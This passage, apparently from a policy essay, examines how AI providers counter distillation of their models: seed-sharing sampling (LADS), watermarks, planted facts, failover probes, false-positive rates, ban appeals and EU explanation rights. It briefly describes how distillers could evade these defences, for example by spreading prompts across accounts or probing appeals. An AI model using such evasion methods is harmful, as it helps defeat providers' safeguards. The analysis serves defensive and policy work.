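Unannounced changes can also become public quickly when many people use the same product. In October 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it was refusing to work on their games. Tom's Hardware reports that an Anthropic employee then confirmed that the company had added two sentences to the program's instructions to stop it from recreating other people's games. The case suggests that a provider shouldn't count on keeping a widely applied change secret, although refusals are easier to notice than slightly worse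 answers and this change had nothing to do with distillation.

Sending a suspect's requests to a weaker model has much the same problems. The provider doesn't have to invent errors and saves computing costs, but a distiller can detect the switch with the same test questions. Zhang and colleagues similarly used a benchmark to show that resellers' versions of a Gemini model performed far worse than Google's own. If the provider still charges for the better model, a wrongly flagged customer can also complain about the bill. Telling the customer about the switch would remove much of the objection, but would reveal that the account had been flagged.

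Secretly altering answers is easiest to defend when the provider already has enough evidence to ban the account and the answers go only to the distiller. Few accounts on a proxy network would meet the second condition.

### Planted data and watermarks

A provider can also change answers to recognise them later. It might give suspected distillers an invented fact, such as the name of a chemical that doesn't exist, and then ask newly released models about it. A model that repeats the invention probably learned it from those answers. This is a form of honeypot, or bait that exposes whoever takes it. However, a wrongly suspected customer may believe the invented fact, and once anyone publishes it, other models can learn it from the published text.

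A watermark avoids planting a falsehood. It is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but someone with the secret key can measure. Diao and colleagues cite Sander and colleagues (2024), who found that traces of a watermark survive in a student model even when only a small part of its training data was watermarked. Most watermarking schemes slightly alter the model's choice of words, and none prevents copying. But a watermark could supply evidence that the public accusations have so far lacked. If the provider gave the key to an independent laboratory, the laboratory could test a rival's model itself without seeing any customer's payment data or metadata.

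### Making extra accounts less useful

Diao and colleagues propose Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), a defence that doesn't require the provider to identify distillers. LADS changes the random numbers a model uses to write its answers. A model normally draws new random numbers for each request, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. A program generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same prompt with the same seed gives the same answer.

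LADS chooses the seed in four steps:

1. It converts the prompt into an embedding and uses this to assign the prompt to a bucket of similar prompts.
2. It adds one to a counter of how many prompts this account has sent in that bucket.
3. It turns the bucket number and the count into a seed, using a secret function.
4. The model writes its answer as usual, with the random numbers from that seed.

In symbols, the seed for account u and bucket i is

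$$
s=\mathrm{SG}(i,\,a_u[i])
$$

where a is the counter and SG is the secret function, which never gives two different pairs the same seed. An account's third question in bucket 12 therefore gets a different seed from its second or fourth. But it gets the same seed as every other account's third question in bucket 12.

Diao and colleagues guarantee that, for a customer with one account, each possible answer is as likely as it would be without LADS and repeated answers remain independent of one another. The guarantee assumes only that the generated numbers are as good as random, a standard assumption in cryptography. The customer therefore cannot tell from their own answers that LADS is running.

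A distiller who pools many accounts gets repetition. If 50 new accounts each send the same maths problem once, they receive 50 copies of one solution instead of 50 different solutions. Diao and colleagues first analyse the simplest case, in which there are no prompts and each of K accounts collects T outputs. They measure the gap between a student's error on the data it trained on and its error on new data. The bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to

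$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}\ \text{ with ordinary sampling},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\ \text{ with LADS}
$$

so the extra accounts no longer help. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger under LADS than it would otherwise be.

Real prompts weaken the effect, because two different prompts give different answers even with the same seed. The bound then shrinks with the square root of NT, where N is the number of buckets that the distiller's task covers, and some further error remains because the prompts in a bucket aren't identical. LADS should therefore work best against a distiller who uses many accounts to collect answers on a narrow subject, and less well against one who wants general ability and sends prompts on everything.

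To test this on language models, Diao and colleagues had a large Qwen model write nine rephrasings of each maths or coding prompt and answer all ten versions. To imitate imperfect sorting, they had prompts in the same bucket share a seed 70% of the time. They then trained smaller student models on the answers. The table shows the share of test problems each student solved.

| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers |
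|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (harder maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still gained 56% to 81% as much as they would have from ordinary answers. LADS made distillation less efficient, but every student improved substantially. The paper's text reports a larger effect on GSM8K than these figures show. It gives gains of 11.2 and 35.1 points under LADS, while the table implies 19.1 and 36.4.

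In an image experiment with 50 accounts and a million requests, the result depended heavily on how completely the accounts shared their randomness. Diao and colleagues scored the student's images by their distance from real ones, so a higher score means worse images. The score was 8.5 with ordinary sampling and 29.8 with full sharing. It was 21.1 when the strength of the sharing and the accuracy of the sorting were both 90%, but only 9.2 when both were 70%. A provider that sorts prompts poorly might get little protection.

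An attacker could discover LADS by sending the same first prompt from two new accounts and comparing the answers. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller might then send all similar prompts through one account, or rewrite them to land in different buckets. They think the buckets would be hard to work out but don't claim that this makes the system secure. Even without knowing the exact buckets, a distiller could avoid much of the repetition by roughly sorting prompts by topic and giving each account its own topics. But each account would then send an unusually narrow set of prompts, and tests of an account's whole query stream are better at detecting that. LADS may therefore be most useful when combined with account-level detection.

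Shared seeds have modest drawbacks for honest users. A university that evaluates a model from many accounts would get less varied answers than it expects, so Diao and colleagues recommend offering such users a route without shared seeds. Full sharing could also cause trouble for people who never pool their answers. Two students who each open an account and paste in the same essay question could receive the same essay, and their teacher might reasonably conclude that one had copied from the other.

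The experiments also don't show how much LADS would reduce the value of reasoning traces, which distillers want most, because Diao and colleagues switched off the large model's reasoning mode.

### Slowing accounts to see whether they are connected

A mild response can also help a provider investigate. Khilar considers a test in which the provider slows a suspected group of accounts at random times and watches whether their work moves to other accounts. The advisory says that distillers' software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The test would use this switching, called failover, to find related accounts even when they share no card, address or template.

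Suppose the provider slows the group during five randomly chosen hours out of ten. If another account's five busiest hours are the same five, the chance of a coincidence is 1 in 252. Because the provider chose the hours at random, a daily routine or a news event can't easily explain the match. But a provider that compares 100,000 other accounts would expect about 400 matches by chance. Slowing the group for ten randomly chosen hours out of 20 reduces the expected number of chance matches to about 0.5.

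A short slowdown reveals less to the operator than a ban does, because slower service could also come from a busy server or a bad connection. An operator who suspects a test can let requests wait instead of moving them, though this slows the campaign. The operator may also move the work to another company's model, where the provider can't see it. Honest customers in the group are delayed too, which could be serious for a business that answers its own customers in real time.

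The larger problem is that legitimate companies also use failover. In Khilar's study, the test raised false alarms on 82–98% of legitimate teams whose software switched accounts this way. Those accounts probably were working together, as the test indicated, but that isn't abuse. The test is more informative when the account owners claim to be unrelated. An honest team can usually register its accounts under one company name, and the provider can check for that before slowing anyone down.

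## Wrongly flagged customers, appeals and the duty to give reasons

All the detectors described so far flag some honest customers, such as companies running a benchmark and teams whose software switches between accounts. A provider needs to know how many of the accounts it bans belong to honest customers, and it can't work that out from an error rate alone.

### How rare abuse turns small error rates into many wrongful bans

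Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are abusive, and its detector catches 90% of those, or 4,500. If the false positive rate is 0.1% per account, the detector also flags 995 of the 995,000 honest accounts. Precision is then 4,500 out of 5,495, or 82%. With a rate of 1%, it flags 9,950 honest accounts and precision falls to 31%, so a flagged customer is more likely to be honest than abusive. In general,

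$$
\text{precision}=\frac{rs}{rs+f(1-s)}
$$

where s is the share of accounts that are abusive, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate per account. The table keeps r at 90%.

| Share of accounts that are abusive | Precision, false positive rate 0.1% | Precision, false positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 31% |
| 5% | 98% | 83% |

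The same detector can therefore be excellent on a group of accounts where abuse is common and nearly useless on one where it is rare. To reach 99% precision in the middle row, it could flag at most about 45 honest accounts, or one in 22,000.

Outsiders don't know which row describes a real provider. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's IPO filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share of accounts could be much lower, because a distiller buys far more than an ordinary customer, or higher, because many fraudulent accounts pay nothing.

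Repeated checks increase the number of customers wrongly flagged. If the 0.1% rate applies to a weekly check and errors are independent from week to week, about 5% of honest accounts, or around 50,000 in the example, will be flagged at least once in a year.

### What Anthropic's 0.1% measures

Anthropic's claimed false positive rate of less than 0.1% is probably a rate per request. The Tribune attributes it to the two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and that classifier classifies requests. If so, the figure is of very little use for estimating how many honest customers lose their accounts.

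Even per request, the 0.1% could be the share of honest requests that are blocked or the share of blocked requests that are honest. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100,000 are extraction attempts, and the classifier blocks 90,000 of those. Under the first meaning, it also blocks 9,900 of the 9.9 million honest requests, so about one blocked request in ten is honest. Under the second, it blocks only about 90 honest requests. The first is the usual definition of a false positive rate, but the second would matter more to a customer who has to pay for a blocked request.

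Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the company bills for requests refused before any output in three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and reasoning extraction. It chose these categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. A refusal in the cybersecurity category is free, which suggests that Anthropic considers that classifier less precise.

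Errors can also be very uneven across customers even when the average is low. According to the same documentation, a reasoning-extraction refusal often comes from a prompt that asks Claude to fill in a scratchpad before answering, or to include a "reasoning" field in structured output. Many developers have written such prompts for innocent reasons. If a developer's software adds such a field to every request, nearly all of its requests could fail while the average error rate across all customers stays below 0.1%. The developer can fix this by changing the prompt, but only if they know what to change.

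Anthropic made the measurement itself, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that no independent audit has confirmed the company's results. To measure false positives, someone has to decide which flagged requests were legitimate, and a company's reviewers may make the same mistakes as the classifier they are checking. The count may also miss customers who give up after a wrongful refusal.

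An outside auditor could test part of the claim fairly easily by sending 3,000 legitimate requests. If the true rate were 0.1%, the auditor would have only about a 5% chance of seeing none blocked. Seeing no blocks would therefore be good evidence of a lower rate, though only for requests like the ones in the test. Wrongful bans would be harder to check because the auditor would need the account records.

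### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, gives 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026. The figures for late 2025 come from the January 2026 edition of that page, and earlier figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated by division.

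| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or worked through a backlog, since a reversal in one period can concern a ban from an earlier one. Its totals combine every kind of violation, from distillation to opening an account in an unsupported country, and don't separate API customers from chatbot users.

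The 10.6% in the last column is the share of appeals that led to a reversal, so it depends on who appeals and how well the reviewers judge the appeals. A false positive rate would instead be a share of all honest accounts, most of which were never banned.

In the earlier example, 4,500 abusive and 995 honest accounts were banned. Suppose 30% of the honest owners appeal, and reviewers reinstate 80% of them, along with 2% of the abusers who appeal. With the same detector and the same number of honest accounts banned, about 46% of appeals succeed if 5% of the abusers appeal, but only 11% succeed if half of them do.

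The true number of mistaken bans could be lower or higher than the 42,000 reversals. A reviewer may reinstate someone who did break a rule but seems unlikely to do it again, which would make the count too high. But some honest customers don't appeal, and some of the 356,000 appeals that did not lead to a reversal may have deserved one. Experienced reviewers could produce a better estimate by re-examining a random sample of bans, including unappealed ones, but Anthropic's page has no such estimate.

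Appealing also takes some effort. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account to reach the form, and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. If a customer banned by mistake gives up waiting and opens a second account, Anthropic then has a valid reason to ban them, because its *Usage Policy* forbids getting around a ban with a different account.

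### Three disputed suspensions

Tom's Hardware reported that Belo, an Argentine start-up, lost access to Claude across the whole company, on more than 60 accounts, after receiving what it described as a vague notice about a policy violation. Belo could appeal only through an online form. It got its access back after about 15 hours, but the alleged violation remains unclear.

A suspension can also affect a business unevenly. One company reportedly found that its administrators were locked out of Claude while its API keys kept working and it still received a renewal bill. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this account. If it is accurate, the people who needed to check the company's use and spending could no longer do so.

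In the second dispute, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for a user. TechCrunch reported that the stated reason was "suspicious" activity and that Anthropic reinstated him within hours, after the case attracted public attention. An Anthropic engineer said the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

Some people doubted this because of a wider dispute. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026), in April Anthropic had stopped letting tools like OpenClaw use subscription allowances, and Steinberger accused the company of copying popular features and then shutting out open-source competitors. The engineer may well have been right, and an unrelated signal may have triggered the ban, but outsiders can't tell without a specific reason from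 Anthropic. The quick reinstatement is also poor evidence of how appeals normally work, because few banned customers can attract so much public attention.

The third dispute concerns Google, which banned users of its Gemini CLI and Antigravity programming tools in 2026 for connecting outside software to their subscriptions. A user called ilya defended the bans in a post on Google's developer forum, *Thank you to the Google for the ToS enforcement*. The user claimed that some subscribers on a $20 plan were using up to 1.2 billion tokens a month and slowing the service for everyone else. The user also quoted a clause in Antigravity's terms that lists OpenClaw as an example of forbidden software.

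Others said they hadn't known. Another forum post, *Seeking help for an account suspension*, suggested that the cause might be a connection between Claude Code and Antigravity, and asked how long appeals usually took. Someone replying to the first post on behalf of Google's team then announced an automated reversal of the ban for every affected account.

That reversal doesn't show whether the detector made mistakes. Many of the users had probably done what the terms forbade, so by the usual definition they were not false positives. Google may have decided that a ban was too harsh for people it could have told to disconnect a program. Reversing all the bans at once would also have reinstated any deliberate abusers in the group.

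### What delay does to an honest customer

A short delay might have prevented some of these mistakes by giving the provider time to ring the company and ask.

But waiting also makes mistakes harder to undo. Suppose a developer's contractor runs an unusual test on March 3 and the provider bans the account on March 24. The developer will probably look for the cause in activity from March 23. By the time anyone mentions the test, the contractor may have left, and either side may have deleted the logs. Meanwhile, the developer has kept paying for the service and building products on it, so the ban does more damage than it would have three weeks earlier.

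According to EconoTimes, Anthropic acknowledges in its share filing that it can record revenue from a customer before it detects a violation and cuts off access. If a provider deliberately delayed enforcement, it would be taking that money after it had detected the violation, or thought it had. It should at least refund customers who turn out to be innocent.

Ban waves carry a further risk because their errors may be related. Suppose a provider bans 5,000 accounts in each wave and 2% of its bans are wrong on average. If the errors are independent, nearly every wave will include between 75 and 125 honest customers. If they come from a faulty rule for linking accounts, 49 waves might contain no errors and the fiftieth might consist entirely of honest customers. The average is the same, but in the second case 5,000 people may appeal on the same day to a team that normally handles a hundred appeals.

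The provider can guard against this by checking a random sample before the wave. If 5% of the accounts in a group are honest, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Closing a few accounts first and waiting for complaints would also expose a bad rule, but it would warn the operator of a real campaign early.

### Reasons and appeals as a source of leaks

An honest customer who receives only the words "suspicious activity" can't correct a misunderstanding. If the notice said "your account sent 900 requests an hour through a template shared with 40 others", a company could explain that the 40 accounts are its own. But a distiller could learn from the same notice to change the template and slow down, so a detailed notice makes the provider the oracle described earlier.

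Naming only a broad category of violation gives away much less. A distiller already knows that it is distilling, so a ban notice for "unauthorised distillation" tells it little except that it was caught. The same two words would explain nearly everything to a machine-learning teacher wrongly flagged over a set of worked solutions. The main exception is an operator who breaks several rules at once. If a reseller uses stolen cards and also sells its traffic logs for training, the category will show which activity the provider noticed.

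Providers already accept this tradeoff for single requests. Anthropic names the category in most refusals, even though attackers can test what triggers a refusal much faster than what triggers a ban. One of these categories, help with developing competing AI models, covers the same activity as the once-secret safeguard that Anthropic made visible after the protests over Claude Fable 5. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the greater openness but thought Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal altogether.

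Appeals can leak information too. An operator who has lost 300 accounts can appeal for ten of them and give a different innocent explanation each time. If the provider reinstates the two described as university projects, the operator knows what to claim next time. A reviewer's questions may reveal even more. A reviewer who asks why an account shares a payment card with one in Singapore confirms that the provider has linked the two accounts.

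These tests are slow, and each one brings an account back to the provider's attention. The provider can make them less useful by sending all appeals from a linked group to the same reviewer, who will see that the explanations conflict. It can also ask for proof of identity, and state its final decision without listing the evidence behind it. An honest company can usually produce a contract or a registration number, but a hobbyist may have no such documents.

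None of this justifies refusing appeals. An honest customer with one account has no other remedy, and a large operator can learn from bans even without an appeals process.

### European rules on explaining a ban

In the European Union, the law sometimes determines how much a provider has to explain. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they suspend or close an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. The statement must include the facts the provider relied on, whether it used automated tools, which rule the customer broke and how to challenge the decision. It must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which leaves the provider some room to protect its methods.

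It is doubtful whether Article 17 covers AI APIs. The article applies to hosting services, and the DSA defines hosting as storing information provided by a user at that user's request. A customer who sends a prompt is asking for an answer, and the provider usually keeps the prompt for its own purposes. Features for storing files or publishing conversations look more like hosting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of the Claude.ai chatbot fall under the Act, and its figures cover only those.

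Article 17 is also limited to cases where the provider objects to information that the customer supplied. A ban for extracting a model's reasoning through prompts might qualify, but one for using a stolen card or reselling access probably would not. Where it applies, the Article doesn't prohibit delayed bans, since the provider must give reasons only when it imposes the restriction. Secretly cutting off part of the service would be harder to reconcile with the Article.

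The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers more services, because it applies to any service that processes personal data. But it protects only individuals, so a freelance developer could rely on it but a company like Belo could not.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but a provider that relies on it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

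A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be.

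That last suggestion is awkward for abuse detection. "We would not have banned you if you had sent 400 requests an hour instead of 900" is a clear explanation, but it also helps an attacker narrow down the limit. The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secret protection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A provider can therefore argue for keeping its thresholds secret, but it can't make that decision alone.

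A closer parallel came before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and in a related case it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used automated fraud scores. The court ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding the explanation altogether, given how badly the decisions had affected the drivers.

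The drivers had lost their income, so the effect on them was plainly significant. A freelancer who can't deliver work without Claude might be in a similar position, but a student who has two other chatbots probably isn't. The rulings suggest that a ban still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves whatever the detector recommends. If a person really makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the provider has a stronger case for explaining less.

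People can use their right of access before a ban as well as after one. Someone running several accounts could request all the personal data held on each, hoping to find a fraud flag. Providers normally have a month to reply, so a short delay before a ban would often end before the reply is due. Providers can also ask for proof of identity if they have reasonable doubts, which someone using a false name will find hard to supply. A provider that leaves flagged accounts open for months may have to reply before the ban, and would then need a legal basis for withholding the flag.

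### Workable compromises

I think naming the category of violation is the easiest improvement, because it requires the provider to reveal so little. If the ban was delayed, the notice could also give the approximate period of the violation, such as "in the first half of March". This would help the developer who ran the unusual test, but it would also narrow an attacker's search. A provider protecting a fragile signal might therefore leave the period out of the notice and give it only to customers who have verified their identity.

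Human review before a ban can greatly improve precision. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, suppose reviewers clear 90% of the honest accounts and mistakenly clear 5% of the abusive ones. That leaves 995 honest accounts and 4,275 abusive ones to be banned, so precision rises from 31% to 81%. At ten minutes a case, the review takes about 2,400 hours. But reviewing the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in six months at the same pace would take around 1,900 full-time reviewers, many of them looking at obvious fakes. Providers will have to save careful review for accounts with a payment history, real businesses, and large groups of accounts linked by a single rule.

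Reviewers also have to read customers' data, which may include legal advice or medical records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers in regulated industries want their own staff to do the review. Under the arrangement it describes, automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and Anthropic's staff don't have to review it. Leaving review to the customer makes sense for a bank whose employee may be misusing the account, but it would be useless if the customer itself were distilling the model.

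Warnings suit rules that are already public. Google could have given Antigravity users a week to disconnect outside software and lost very little, because the terms already named the software. A warning to a suspected distiller, however, has the same drawback as an early ban. Anthropic's *Trust and safety warnings and appeals* explains that the company warns users whose prompts seem to break its policy. For API customers, these warnings depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, so a business that serves many users may not be warned about the first few incidents.

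Restrictions can also grow in stages, from a lower limit to a temporary suspension and then closure. OpenAI tells users that a temporary safety suspension doesn't by itself mean their account is permanently closed. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* adds that users can also appeal a warning, which lets an honest customer correct a mistake before losing access. Anthropic uses identity checks as an intermediate step in some cases of suspected fraud. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), users may have to supply a government document and a live selfie. This inconveniences honest users, but much less than a ban would.

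Established customers have the best claim to advance notice, because they depend most on the service and would find it hardest to disappear. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic applied one new restriction on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only to API accounts opened since August 31, which spared older customers a sudden change. Account age alone is a poor test, so a provider could instead offer notice to businesses that have proved their identity and paid reliably for, say, a year.

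A provider could give a flagged business two weeks to respond, with a named contact and lower usage limits in the meantime. A stolen key or a dangerous request would still require immediate action. Even during a full suspension, an administrator should be able to see the bills, cancel any remaining API keys and file an appeal.
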